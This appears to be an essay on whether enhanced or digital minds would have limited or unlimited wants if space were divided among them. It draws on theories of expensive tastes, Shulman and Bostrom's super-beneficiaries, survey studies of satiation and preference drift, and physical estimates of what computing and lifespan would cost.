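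People who could edit their own minds could use this therapy on any taste. The photographer could quickly learn to love fishing. Almost nobody could say they were stuck with an expensive taste, so almost nobody would have a claim to compensation under Cohen's distinction. Dworkin makes an exception for cravings people wish they didn't have, and is willing to compensate them. People who could edit themselves would delete those cravings, so his theory would no longer need the exception.

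Cohen does not think that people must always take the therapy. Most lovers of difficult music would choose to keep their taste and be rid only of the expense, and Cohen says we might think it right to provide a concert hall even for people who turn the therapy down. But if a religion required a monument precisely because it was expensive, he would refuse to help the believer, since the expense is part of what the believer wants. By the same test, someone who needs a galaxy to pursue an understanding of nature may have some claim to it, but someone who wants it because it is more than the neighbours can get has none.

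Cohen later went further and distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes that express a judgement about what is valuable (Knight 2009, *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*). He thought it unreasonable to expect people to give up a taste based on such a judgement, even if they had chosen to develop it, because that would alienate them from something deep in themselves. He regarded the high cost of what they value as their bad luck.

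Cohen's revised position also holds people responsible for the expense of a taste instead of for having it. Knight's example is Steve, who cultivated a taste for steak when steaks and hamburgers each cost £2. Steaks now cost £10, a rise he could not have foreseen. Steve has a claim that he would lack if he had seen the rise coming and gambled against it. The woman who enlarges her mind is less like Steve, because she can calculate in advance how much matter and energy a larger mind will need. She might still be unlucky if, for example, unexpected rivals claimed the empty galaxies she had planned to use.

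On Knight's reading, identifying with a taste excuses a person only if the identification came before the taste. Callard's student and Paul's explorer would then be treated differently. The student values music, however dimly, before she learns to love it. The explorer enlarges her mind just to see what happens and identifies with her new appetites only afterwards, so she would have to pay for them herself.

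Knight argues that this division is arbitrary. Someone who tries a drink out of curiosity is also acting on a value judgement, and asking them to suppress that curiosity would also alienate them from something deep. But if curiosity also entitles people to compensation, others must compensate them for almost every taste they choose, and Cohen's position comes close to the equality of welfare that he and Dworkin both rejected. That would be ruinous if people could edit their own minds, because anyone who sincerely valued growth could claim unlimited compensation.

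### How a mind could gain more from each galaxy

The enlarged woman might also defend her claim by saying that she would do more good with a second galaxy than anyone else could. Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to embarrass people who accept this kind of argument. A utilitarian would have to give this creature everything. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a sufficiently large population could produce the same result, and we can imagine such a population.

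Shulman and Bostrom think "utility monster" is potentially offensive, and use "super-beneficiary" for any being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, individually or together:

- **Reproduction.** Software can copy itself in moments, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans and have far stronger claims collectively.
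- **Cost of living.** A digital mind needs no food or housing and doesn't age. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** At first, doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, so extra wealth keeps buying extra subjective years at almost the same rate, until the speed nears the limits of the technology.
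- **More frequent pleasure.** Hunger, boredom and tolerance ration human enjoyment, and engineers could loosen these restrictions.
- **More intense pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or sex act has as much at stake. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and a designed mind might feel pleasures as strong as those pains.
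- **Cheap preferences.** If well-being consists of getting what one wants, a mind that wants only fourteen stars does very well.
- **Strong preferences.** A mind might want things with superhuman intensity, if anyone can make sense of comparing the intensity of different minds' wants.
- **Knowledge, achievement, friendship and virtue.** A digital mind could pursue longer and more intricate projects than any human, and sustain more and deeper friendships.
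- **Size.** Larger or smaller minds than ours may produce more well-being for their cost.

Some of these would be partly open to humans who enhanced themselves or moved onto computers. But radically changing how much pleasure they felt might destroy their identity, so minds designed from scratch would have an advantage.

If a mind's well-being grows more slowly with size than the resources it uses, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most well-being. If it grows faster, a few giant minds are better. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size were exactly human. Under Yudkowsky's cube rule, where the value of a year rises as the cube of a mind's size, one mind ten times human size gets 1,000 times the value from ten times the matter, while ten separate human minds get only ten times the value. If value rose only as the square root of size, the large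 mind would get 3.2 times the value, so ten separate minds would be better.

### Needing more and gaining more

Louis and the utility monster both ask for extra resources, but Louis needs more to be as well off as other people, while the monster gains more from each unit. Kaplow's definition of an expensive taste helps to distinguish them. If a person likes a good that costs $10 instead of $5, but gets twice the benefit from each purchase, the same money leaves them exactly as well off as somebody who likes the cheaper good. Their taste therefore isn't expensive in Kaplow's sense. Likewise, if a mind costs twice as much to run but has twice the well-being, its size doesn't make it worse off.

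In symbols, let well-being be

u(r) = A × r / (r + k)

where A is the most well-being the person could ever have. An expensive taste raises k and leaves A alone. The table gives four people two and a half galaxies each, and measures well-being in units of one fully satisfied ordinary person.

| Person | A | k | Well-being | Gain from one more galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 1 | one star | 1 | 10⁻¹² |
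| Person with an expensive taste | 1 | 1,000 galaxies | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| Super-beneficiary with a large appetite | 1,000,000 | 1,000 galaxies | 2,500 | 990 |
| Super-beneficiary with a small appetite | 1,000,000 | one star | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ |

Someone who wanted everyone to be equally well off would give the next galaxy to the person with the expensive taste, who is by far the worst off. A utilitarian would give it to the super-beneficiary with the large appetite. Neither would give it to the super-beneficiary with the small appetite, who is better off than everyone else put together and has almost no use for more. Someone who is extraordinarily good at turning resources into well-being is therefore a utility monster only if they also continue to want more.

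In the table, the person with the expensive taste gains about a billion times as much from another galaxy as the ordinary person does. Kaplow observes that a utilitarian would give less to people with expensive tastes if each unit of resources did less for them. But when everybody else is already satisfied, each unit does more for the people with expensive tastes. A utilitarian would then give the neighbours' spare galaxies even to Louis, which is a less comfortable result for Dworkin's side.

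All this assumes that someone can measure A. Choices don't reveal it, because a person whose utility function is multiplied by a million will choose exactly as before. Shulman and Bostrom describe methods that give every agent's preferences equal influence. These would in effect set A to one for everybody and mostly eliminate super-beneficiaries whose claims rest on the strength of their preferences. But such methods might give a thermostat as much weight as a person. Weighting people by their bargaining power avoids that problem but comes close to "might makes right". The enlarged woman may sincerely report that her joys are a million times deeper than ours, but there is no agreed way to check.

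Super-beneficiaries are a problem even for people who reject utilitarianism. If a state paid an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds, the number of digital minds could grow until the payment fell below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead rationed the money by how much each recipient would benefit, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

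Shulman and Bostrom propose that humans keep 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by this, and they suggest that ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything. The affectable universe has 20 billion galaxies, so the human portion would be two million galaxies, or about 24 million stars for each person now alive. If k is one star, each person would be within one part in 24 million of complete satisfaction. If people later chose to want more, raising k to one galaxy, the same stars would give them about 0.02% of complete satisfaction.

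## What studies of people today show about limits to wanting

People who can edit their desires will start from the desires they already have, so it matters whether ordinary wants have limits. Economics textbooks often assume they don't. Researchers have tested this by asking people how much they want, whether their standards rise as they grow richer, and how happy they are at different incomes.

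### A lottery with a prize of $100 billion

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money it would take. In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022), Bain explains that people might have held back if they imagined earning the money through long hours, risky investments or crime. The researchers therefore offered a choice of imaginary lotteries with equal odds. The prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

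Someone with unlimited wants should always choose the top prize. Between 8% and 39% of people did so, depending on the country, with almost 40% in Indonesia and fewer than 20% in the UK. In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. A country's level of economic development made no difference. People with unlimited wants tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence.

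Turning down free money is strange even for someone who is easily satisfied, because they could give away whatever they didn't need. Some people may have chosen a smaller prize because a huge fortune on Earth attracts thieves, begging letters and envy. Their answers would then be evidence that great wealth has drawbacks, which owning a distant galaxy might not have.

Someone who answers $10 million could also have an open-ended desire for time. At a real return of 2%, that sum pays $200,000 a year forever, enough for someone to live comfortably for a million years. But a star's fuel doesn't grow as invested money does, so each extra year of life would use up more of it.

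The people who chose $100 billion are also hard to interpret. They were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, but they ranked helping others no higher among their values. Someone with logarithmic utility would choose the top prize just as readily as someone with linear utility, but would be much easier to bargain with. If a quarter of humanity, about two billion people, would choose the top prize, far fewer could have linear desires.

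### Whether new wants replace old ones

Even if people can name a sum that would satisfy them, they might want more once they had it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that they do, using American surveys from 1975 to 1991. The surveys listed ten goods, such as a second car, a holiday home and foreign travel, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people went on wanting about two more goods than they owned, however much their incomes rose.

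Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same surveys with all 11,865 participants, because Easterlin had used only selected groups. About a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

Reviewers objected that a list of ten goods leaves out most of what people might want. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain replies that nobody raised this objection when Easterlin used the list to argue the opposite. That is a fair complaint about the reviewers, but the objection still matters, because someone who owns all ten goods counts as having no unfulfilled wants, even if they want a yacht. The surveys also asked more general questions, and only about half of the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s,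 so the desire for wealth can change within a generation.

Many people also seem content with less than the greatest possible happiness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* describes a survey of 13,000 people in 49 countries. Only about 15% chose the highest level of life satisfaction on the scale as their ideal. About a quarter were below the maximum and didn't wish to be any happier. A plan for dividing space might satisfy such people without making their lives as good as possible.

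### How standards rise with income

The Dutch economist Bernard van Praag measured how people's standards change with their income. From 1971 he and his colleagues, known as the Leyden school, asked people what household income they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good or very good. Van Praag's *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept* (1988) gives a typical set of answers: 25, 35, 45, 70, 120 and 160. Some people named much higher incomes than others, and some spread their answers more widely. But once van Praag adjusted for each person's average and spread on a logarithmic scale, the six labels fell at nearly the same points for everyone. He used the average as a measure of each person's standard.

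Richer people gave higher numbers. Van Praag called this "preference drift", and found that the standard S rises with a household's own income y roughly as

S ∝ y^b

where b averages about 0.6. If b were 0, everyone would have the same idea of a good income. If b were 1, standards would rise as fast as income, and people would never feel any better off.

Suppose a household earns $50,000 and considers $100,000 a good income, and that this standard rises with income to the power of 0.6. Its income would catch up with its standard at about $283,000, which is 5.7 times its starting income rather than double. If its income rose a thousandfold to $50 million, its standard would rise by a factor of 1,000^0.6, or about 63, to $6.3 million. The household would then earn about eight times what it considered good.

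The table applies the same formula to larger fortunes. In the last column, a person starts with one star, which half satisfies them, and then receives an equal share of two and a half galaxies, or 2.4 × 10¹¹ stars.

| b | Rise in standard when income rises 1,000-fold | Rise in income that closes a twofold gap | Stars that half satisfy the person after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4-fold | 2.4-fold | 190 |
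| 0.4 | 16-fold | 3.2-fold | 36,000 |
| 0.6 | 63-fold | 5.7-fold | 6.7 million |
| 0.9 | 500-fold | 1,000-fold | 17 billion |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | Never closes | 240 billion |

With b at 0.6, the person would have more than 99.99% of the possible value, even though their standard had risen almost seven millionfold. With b at 0.9, they would have 93%. With b at 1, they would have 50%, the same as with one star.

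Estimates of b vary but are generally well below 1. *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (Van Praag, 2004) estimates it at 0.53, using German data from 1997. The value was 0.47 for the income people called very low and 0.57 for the income they called very good, so people's current income affects their idea of a very good income more than their idea of a very low one. Van Praag did not find the complete adaptation that some psychologists and economists had suggested.

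Knight and Gunatilaka (2009), in *Income, Aspirations and the Hedonic Treadmill in a Poor Society*, surveyed about 9,000 households in rural China and asked for the minimum income they needed. Households with 10% more income gave a minimum about 2% higher, an elasticity of about 0.2. The estimate rose above 0.5 when they used a statistical method intended to isolate the effect of income on aspirations. They also report a Swiss estimate of about 0.4 by Alois Stutzer. These studies used different questions, and income may affect a family's idea of a good life more than it affects the minimum the family needs.

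Most of these estimates come from comparing richer and poorer people at one time. Ambitious people may earn more because they already had high standards, which would make b look too large. Standards may also take years to catch up with a rise in income, which would make b look too small. Studies that follow the same people over time help with both problems. Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and MacCulloch followed about 8,000 West Germans from 1984 to 2000 and found that an income rise had about 42% as much effect on life satisfaction after four years as after one. That is close to the 40% that would remain if b were 0.6.

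Preference drift also affects how people bargain, because they judge a possible gain by their present standard, which will rise if they get it. With b at 0.6, someone offered a second galaxy would expect two and a half times the lasting improvement they would experience. People may therefore fight hard for resources that would do little for them.

Van Praag's surveys show only that income can rise faster than people's standards for it. Their highest category is "very good", so they can't show whether people who reach it stop wanting more.

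### Whether happiness levels off

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income but stopped rising somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. He asked people to rate how they felt at moments during the day. Kahneman and Deaton had asked about the previous day with yes-or-no questions, which can't record improvement in someone who already answers yes.

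The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 20% of people. For people overall, it rose in proportion to the logarithm of income. *Can money buy happiness?* (Suliman, 2023) reports that for most Americans the rise continued up to incomes of $500,000.

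A logarithmic curve slows down without ever flattening, so if this one continues, there is no income at which the next doubling adds nothing.

We can't tell from the surveys whether the curve continues, because a bounded curve can look logarithmic over the range they cover. For example, suppose satisfaction equals r / (r + k), where r is annual income and k is $90,000. Between $30,000 and $270,000, this function stays within one percentage point of a curve that rises steadily with the logarithm of income. At $500,000 the difference is still only about four points. But someone with this function would be 99% satisfied at $9 million a year.

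Data on very rich people are a better test. Donnelly and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires and found that those worth more than roughly $8 million to $10 million were modestly happier than those worth less. Killingsworth reported in 2024 that people worth millions or billions were substantially happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year. These results suggest that if happiness stops rising with money, it does so somewhere above a good salary. Part of the difference may arise because happy people get rich more easily, or because the rich enjoy outranking others.

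Money may also matter less in societies that depend on it less. According to *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, people in some communities with little money report being as satisfied with their lives as people in the wealthiest countries do. The link between income and happiness therefore probably depends partly on what a society expects people to buy.

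Happiness surveys are also limited as evidence about desire. On any scale with a highest score, reported happiness must eventually level off, even if people's desires do not. People may also want things that never make them happier. For example, a collector could want every galaxy within reach even if the last one brought no more pleasure than the first.

### Whether richer people give more away

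If selfish wants level off, people should give away a larger share of their money as they get richer. Barnett doubted that they do, and Giving USA, an annual report on American charity, supports that doubt. Total giving has stayed around 2% of the economy since the 1970s, while real income per person has more than doubled.

Billionaires provide a stronger test of whether people's utility from their own spending is bounded than a doubling of income does. Suppose it is bounded, and a household that gives away 3% of its money has reached half the maximum. If its utility from helping others is logarithmic, it should give away about 85% once it has 5,000 times as much money. Forethought's figures suggest that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

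This is evidence against the model, but not necessarily against a limit on consumption, because billionaires keep much of what they don't give away invested. They may plan to give later, or they may care less about other people than the average household does. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to expect people with spare galaxies to give them away unprompted.

Experiments on generosity have produced mixed results. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has to accept the division. Vallstrom cites studies in which players gave a smaller share when the sum was larger. But a larger sum makes an equal split more expensive without making the player much richer overall. Vallstrom also cites a study in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. Diminishing returns could explain this, since the same banknote is worth less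 to a rich household.

### How long people want to live

People's demand for resources depends on how long they want to live as well as on their annual income, and even someone with a modest standard of living could have an open-ended desire for more years. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, the median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about 11 years more than life expectancy at the time. When asked about medical treatment that would let people live to at least 120, 56% said they would not want it and 38% said they would, though 68% thought most other people would.

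Many people who want a life of ordinary length may be picturing extra decades of frailty. Donner and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that more people wanted to live to 120 or beyond when they could assume good health, and many chose a life with no limit. The wish for an ordinary lifespan therefore seems to be partly a wish to avoid old age. Anyone who lived long enough to use a share of space for eons would presumably have solved aging.

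People may also judge lifespans, like incomes, against what they expect. An ideal of 90 is about 14% more than a life expectancy of 79. If people always wanted 14% more than they expected, preference drift for lifespan would be complete, and no extension would ever be enough. If the ideal rose more slowly than life expectancy, life expectancy could eventually reach it. There are no polls on this question from 1800, when life expectancy was less than half what it is now, so there is no long record to compare.

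People can also change their answer. Someone who says at 40 that they want to live to 90 may want to live longer once they are 89, especially if they are healthy and have plans.

### The desire to have more than other people

In "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs puts them above their neighbours. He predicted that living standards in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and he thought people would soon be able to meet their absolute needs. But he thought relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living.

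Bostrom takes up this distinction in *Deep Utopia* when he considers why people might keep working after becoming enormously rich. However productive they are, they can still want to be ahead of one another. He gives the example of two billionaires who both want the world's biggest yacht. Their need is relative, so building larger yachts can't satisfy them both.

Comparison with other people affects how much people want. Knight and Gunatilaka found that, other things being equal, people in rural China who compared themselves mainly with others outside their village said they needed about 10% more income than those who compared themselves with their neighbours. They also report that average life satisfaction in China fell from 6.83 to 6.76 between 1995 and 2007, despite rapid economic growth. They think this happened partly because people adapted to their own rising incomes and partly because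 they compared themselves with others.

Preference drift could be much stronger when everyone gets rich at once, because people compare themselves with others. Suppose a person's standard is proportional to their own income to the power 0.6 and their neighbours' income to the power 0.3. If only their own income rises, it must grow 5.7-fold to close a twofold gap between income and standard. If both incomes rise together, the standard rises with income to the power 0.9, and closing the same gap takes about a thousandfold rise. If the power for neighbours' income were 0.4, the standard would rise as fast as income and the gap would never close. Dividing space among everyone would make everyone richer together, so studies of individual raises may understate how far standards would rise. But part of the usual estimate of 0.6 may already reflect comparison with others, since people with high incomes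 tend to have rich neighbours.

### Applying the evidence to enhanced minds

Older people in the lottery study were less likely to have unlimited wants, which is the most encouraging result for very long lives. If getting older makes people easier to satisfy, someone aged 10,000 might be satisfied with very little. But the researchers compared people of different ages at one time, so the young may belong to a more ambitious generation. The effect of age was also weaker in less economically developed countries. Even if wants do shrink with age, the cause may be declining health or the approach of death, and an enhanced person might face neither.

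Preference drift is just as hard to extrapolate. The estimates come from incomes that differ by perhaps a factor of 100, whereas an equal share is 240 billion times as large as one star. An enhanced person might also be able to edit their own preference drift. They could set b to 0 to keep the standards they had when they owned one star, or to 1 if they thought that contentment led to stagnation.

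More fundamentally, no prize in these surveys could buy what might make an enhanced person's demand grow. A lottery winner today can spend more on g, the goods enjoyed each year in the formula for lifetime demand, and may gain a few years of life, but can't buy a mind that runs a thousand times faster or has a thousand times more memory. People who turned down $100 billion were giving up houses, businesses and influence over others. They might have chosen differently if the prize could have bought another thousand years of healthy life, or a mind large enough to find new uses for the money.

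## What longer, faster and larger lives would cost in matter and energy

Physics gives a rough idea of how much matter and energy another thousand years of life or a mind a billion times larger would take, though neither is available today. At any one moment, even a very fast and very large mind would use only a tiny fraction of a share of two and a half galaxies. Extra years are harder to supply, because a person who wants as many as possible could use the whole share.

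### The computing budget of a share

Arbital estimates that solar panels around a star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second. For one mind, it multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses (connections) per neuron and by 100 operations per synapse per second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. The figure of 10²⁵ minds per star allows each mind ten times that, or 10¹⁷.

Both inputs are uncertain. According to Arbital, 100 operations a second is probably too few to imitate a synapse faithfully, but the brain probably also uses its computing power inefficiently, so the estimate could be too low or too high. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites Moravec's estimate of only 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain, scaled up from a piece of the retina. It also cites Bradbury's rough estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with about the mass of a large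 planet.

The result doesn't seem wildly optimistic when compared with biology. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 10²⁵ minds sharing all of its output would have about 38 watts each, nearly twice the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses.

An equal share, 2.4 × 10¹¹ stars, could therefore run 2.4 × 10³⁶ human-sized minds at once. The table shows how little of that share one person would use.

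| Mind | Operations a second | Fraction of the share's output | Subjective years the share could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human size and speed | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| A million times faster | 10²³ | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 2.4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| A billion times larger | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Both | 10³² | 4 × 10⁻²² | 2.4 × 10³⁶ |

Even the last of these minds needs only a ten-billionth of one star. The right-hand column assumes that each star shines for a billion years, as Arbital does, and that people can store the energy for later. A star then provides 10³⁴ years of human-scale thought. (Reading Arbital's 10²⁵ as complete lives of a century each, instead of minds running side by side, gives only 10²⁷ years, which is far too low.)

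A body, a house and travel take more energy than thinking does. Americans use about 10 kilowatts each for all purposes, about 260 times the 38 watts a machine mind would use. At that rate, a share could still support about 10³⁴ people at once.

Memory needs matter as well as energy, but not much. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, suggest that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could in principle store one bit per atom. They calculate that the ordinary matter of the Milky Way could hold 9.3 × 10⁶⁶ bits this way. Someone who recorded 10¹⁵ bits a year, roughly the rate of continuous high-definition video, would take about 10⁵² years to fill that storage and would run out of energy long before then.

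### Why a mind can't be both huge and fast

According to *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a mind with the architecture of a brain but made of fast electronic circuits could think a million times faster than a human. It would experience a year every thirty seconds, and a person walking to work would seem almost motionless to it. A signal travelling at the speed of light would cover only 300 metres in one subjective second, which is slower than sound seems to us.

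Heat makes the signal delay worse because a mind has to spread out to stay cool. A mind a billion times larger than a human brain, and just as dense, would be a cube about 100 metres across. Light crosses that distance in a third of a microsecond. A mind running a million times faster than a human would experience this as a tolerable third of a second. But if each human-sized part used 38 watts at human speed, and a million times as much at the higher speed, the cube would give off 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. Each square metre of its surface would have to shed about 9,000 times as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface.

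To stay at room temperature by radiating heat into space, this mind would need the surface of a sphere about 5,100 kilometres across, which is larger than the Moon. If its parts were spread over that sphere, a signal would take almost five subjective hours to cross it. Making each operation a thousand times more efficient would shrink the sphere to about 160 kilometres across and the delay to nine subjective minutes. Coolant could also carry heat from a compact core to distant radiators, though only as fast as the fluid can flow.

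At a fixed efficiency, doubling a mind's speed doubles its heat. The sphere's width grows with the square root of the heat, so a signal takes about 1.4 times as long to cross it. Because the mind is also running twice as fast, the crossing feels about 2.8 times as long. A small mind can be made very fast, or a large one moderately fast, but a mind that was both large and very fast would behave more and more like many separate minds.

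A signal takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so it could make the trip only 10,000 times in a billion years. If each thought required every part of a galaxy-sized mind to exchange signals with every other part, the mind would have fewer thoughts in that time than a person has in a week. Someone who wanted to use a whole galaxy would therefore have to either become many minds or use it slowly as one mind, over an extremely long life.

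### Why years of life scale with resources

According to the July 2026 reply to *AI 2040* on LessWrong, years of life rise almost in proportion to energy. The reply compares people who own small shares to the poor in rich countries today, who rarely starve but still die for lack of medicine or housing.

The physics mostly supports the claim about energy. Any mind makes errors as it runs, and correcting them uses up energy. Freeman Dyson proposed a way to live forever on a finite store of energy. In a universe that kept getting colder, a mind could hibernate for longer and longer periods and think a little each time it woke. If that worked, one star would last its owner forever, and owning a thousand galaxies would not extend that life. Sandberg and Manheim explain why the plan fails if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. The horizon beyond which nothing can reach us gives off faint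 radiation, which keeps the temperature above a fixed minimum. Each year of thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a person with a thousand times the energy can live a thousand times as long.

It remains to show that a person would want to spend their resources this way, even if their enjoyment of each year levels off. Suppose someone divides a stock of resources R evenly over a life of T years, so that they spend c = R/T a year. Let the value of a year be

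u(c) = 1 − 1/c

One unit of spending makes a year barely worth living, and no amount of spending can raise its value above 1. The person is satiable within every year. The value of the whole life is

V = T × u(R/T) = T − T²/R

Lengthening the life adds years but leaves less to spend on each. The total stops rising when 1 − 2T/R = 0, so the best length is T = R/2, the best spending rate is c = 2, and

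V = R/4

Twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much. The table shows the choice for someone with 1,000 units.

| Spending a year | Years of life | Value of each year | Value of the life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 1.25 | 800 | 0.2 | 160 |

Someone with 2,000 units would make the same choice and live 1,000 years instead of 500. The linear result doesn't depend on this formula, because anyone with twice the resources can live the same kind of life for twice as long.

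A person who insisted on spending 10 a year, instead of choosing the best row of the table, would still have a linear desire, since their life would be worth 0.09R. Some people would reject the best row because they care about the quality of a life and not just the sum of its years. They might prefer 100 years at 90% of full satisfaction to 500 years at 50%.

### Whether people buy years as they grow richer

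*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) uses the same kind of formula to explain why Americans spend so much on medicine. Health care rose from 5.2% of the country's total spending in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 years to 76.9. In the paper's simplest model, a person divides a fixed income between consumption and health, and health spending buys a longer life. The value of the life is its expected length multiplied by the value of each year. Under Hall and Jones's preferred assumption about how fast the returns on consumption diminish, the value of each year is b − 1/c, where b is a constant and c is consumption.

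With b equal to 1, a person who spends c units a year would give up as much as c² − c units for another year of life. At a spending rate of 2, that is 2 units, the same as the cost of another year, which is why 2 was the best rate in the derivation. At a rate of 100, it is 9,900 units, or 99 years of spending at that rate. The amount grows so quickly because a third car does little for someone who is already rich, while another year lets them enjoy everything they have.

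Hall and Jones fitted a fuller model to American data on spending and deaths at each age. In most of their simulations, the ideal share of spending on health passes 30% by the middle of this century, with a range from 23% to 45%. The ideal share is what would be best for people with these preferences, not a forecast of what Americans will spend.

The evidence for the underlying preference is mixed. Hall and Jones cite studies in which the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death rises about twice as fast as income, as their model predicts. But richer Americans don't spend a larger share of their income on health than poorer ones do. Hall and Jones suspect insurance hides the effect, since it limits how much of their own money people can choose to spend on care.

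Extending life with today's medicine also becomes much more expensive with age. Hall and Jones estimate that in 2000 an extra year of life cost about $39,000 for people in their early fifties and $379,000 for those in their early nineties. Even with health spending at twice its present share, their simulations raise life expectancy only to about 81 or 82 by 2050. They note that if nobody could live past 100 at any price, health spending's share would stop rising. A mind on a computer would have no such limit, because its ten-thousandth year would cost the same as its first. An enhanced person might therefore devote nearly all their resources to living longer, which no patient today can usefully do.

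This doesn't prove that the desire for more years is unlimited. Hall and Jones show that the share spent on health would also rise if each added year were worth less than the one before, as long as the value of extra consumption fell faster. Rich people can therefore prefer more years to more consumption and still reach a point where more years hardly matter to them.

### What makes the desire satiable again

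A limit on lifespan is the simplest way to restore satiation. Suppose nobody can live, or wants to live, longer than L years. Once a person has enough resources to live that long comfortably, more can only improve the years they already have, and the value of their life becomes L − L²/R, where R is their stock of resources. This value never exceeds L, and it reaches 99% of L when R is 100L.

Physics may limit how many years a mind can experience. Sandberg and Manheim expect protons to decay eventually, which would destroy all ordinary matter. Experiments have shown only that protons last longer than about 10³⁴ years. If they lasted about that long, a human-sized mind running a million times faster than ours could experience at most 10⁴⁰ subjective years. About a million stars would supply what it needs to keep running, and an equal share of the stars would contain 240,000 times as many. The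 boredom Williams predicted would set a much lower limit.

Satiation also returns if later years count for less. Let the weight a person gives to each year fall by a fraction δ annually. They do best to spend most in the early years, which count most, and to taper down to 2 units a year at the end. Another unit must add the same weighted value whenever they spend it, which gives a spending rate in year t of

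c(t) = 2 × e^(δ(T − t)/2)

Adding up the spending and the value over the whole life then gives

V = R / (4 + δR)

With no discounting, this is R/4 as before. With any discounting, it follows the familiar bounded curve r / (r + k), where k = 4/δ, and the ceiling is 1/δ fully satisfied years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the ceiling is about 33 years, and 13,200 units are enough to get within 1% of it.

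A constant risk of death acts as a discount on future years, because a year is worth less in advance if a person may not live to see it. Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that life expectancy would be 1,400 years if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Fewer than one person in a thousand would reach 10,000, so curing ageing would not by itself give anyone a use for a galaxy's matter and energy.

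Backup copies could make people far safer. If a person kept copies at fifteen sites, each with a one in a thousand chance of destruction each year, and replaced any that were lost, the chance of losing all fifteen in the same year would be 10⁻⁴⁵. But this holds only if the sites fail independently. Copies would not protect against a war that reaches every site, a flaw in software they all run, or a government that seizes the person's whole share of resources.

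If these shared disasters have a one in a trillion chance of killing a person each calendar year, k is less than a millionth of one star's lifetime output for a mind a million times faster and a billion times larger than ours. An equal share would leave that mind almost perfectly satisfied. For an ordinary mind, an equal share provides more than 99% of the possible value unless the combined rate of risk and discounting is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ a year.

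The linear argument therefore holds only if people are almost perfectly patient and almost perfectly safe. Perfect safety is much harder to believe in than perfect patience, which people could choose and which Hanson expects competition to favour. A person who counted their copies' experiences as their own could avoid the problem by living many lives at the same time, but they would then want more copies, not just a longer life.

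A person who discounts the future can also be content at the start of life and want more at the end. With 13,200 units and a 3% annual discount rate, the best plan lasts 307 years, and yearly use falls from 200 units to 2. An extra unit is worth almost nothing at the start but about 10,000 times as much near the end, when most of the stock is gone. A share that seemed lavish at first can therefore come to seem small, even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

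### How much less each added year is worth

In his paper, Bostrom asks how much risk people now alive should accept to get superintelligence sooner, since it might give them more years of life. The answer depends on how they value a very long life compared with an ordinary one. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die at once or live twice as long, even if offered $10,000 as well.

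Bostrom therefore assumes that each added year of life is worth less than the one before. In the main version of this model, the value of a life rises with its quality-adjusted length to the power 0.74. This figure is based on health economics studies, which typically find powers between 0.65 and 0.85. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40, but without time discounting it is worth only 14 times as much. A person with this preference would risk death to double the length of their life only if the chance of success were at least 60%.

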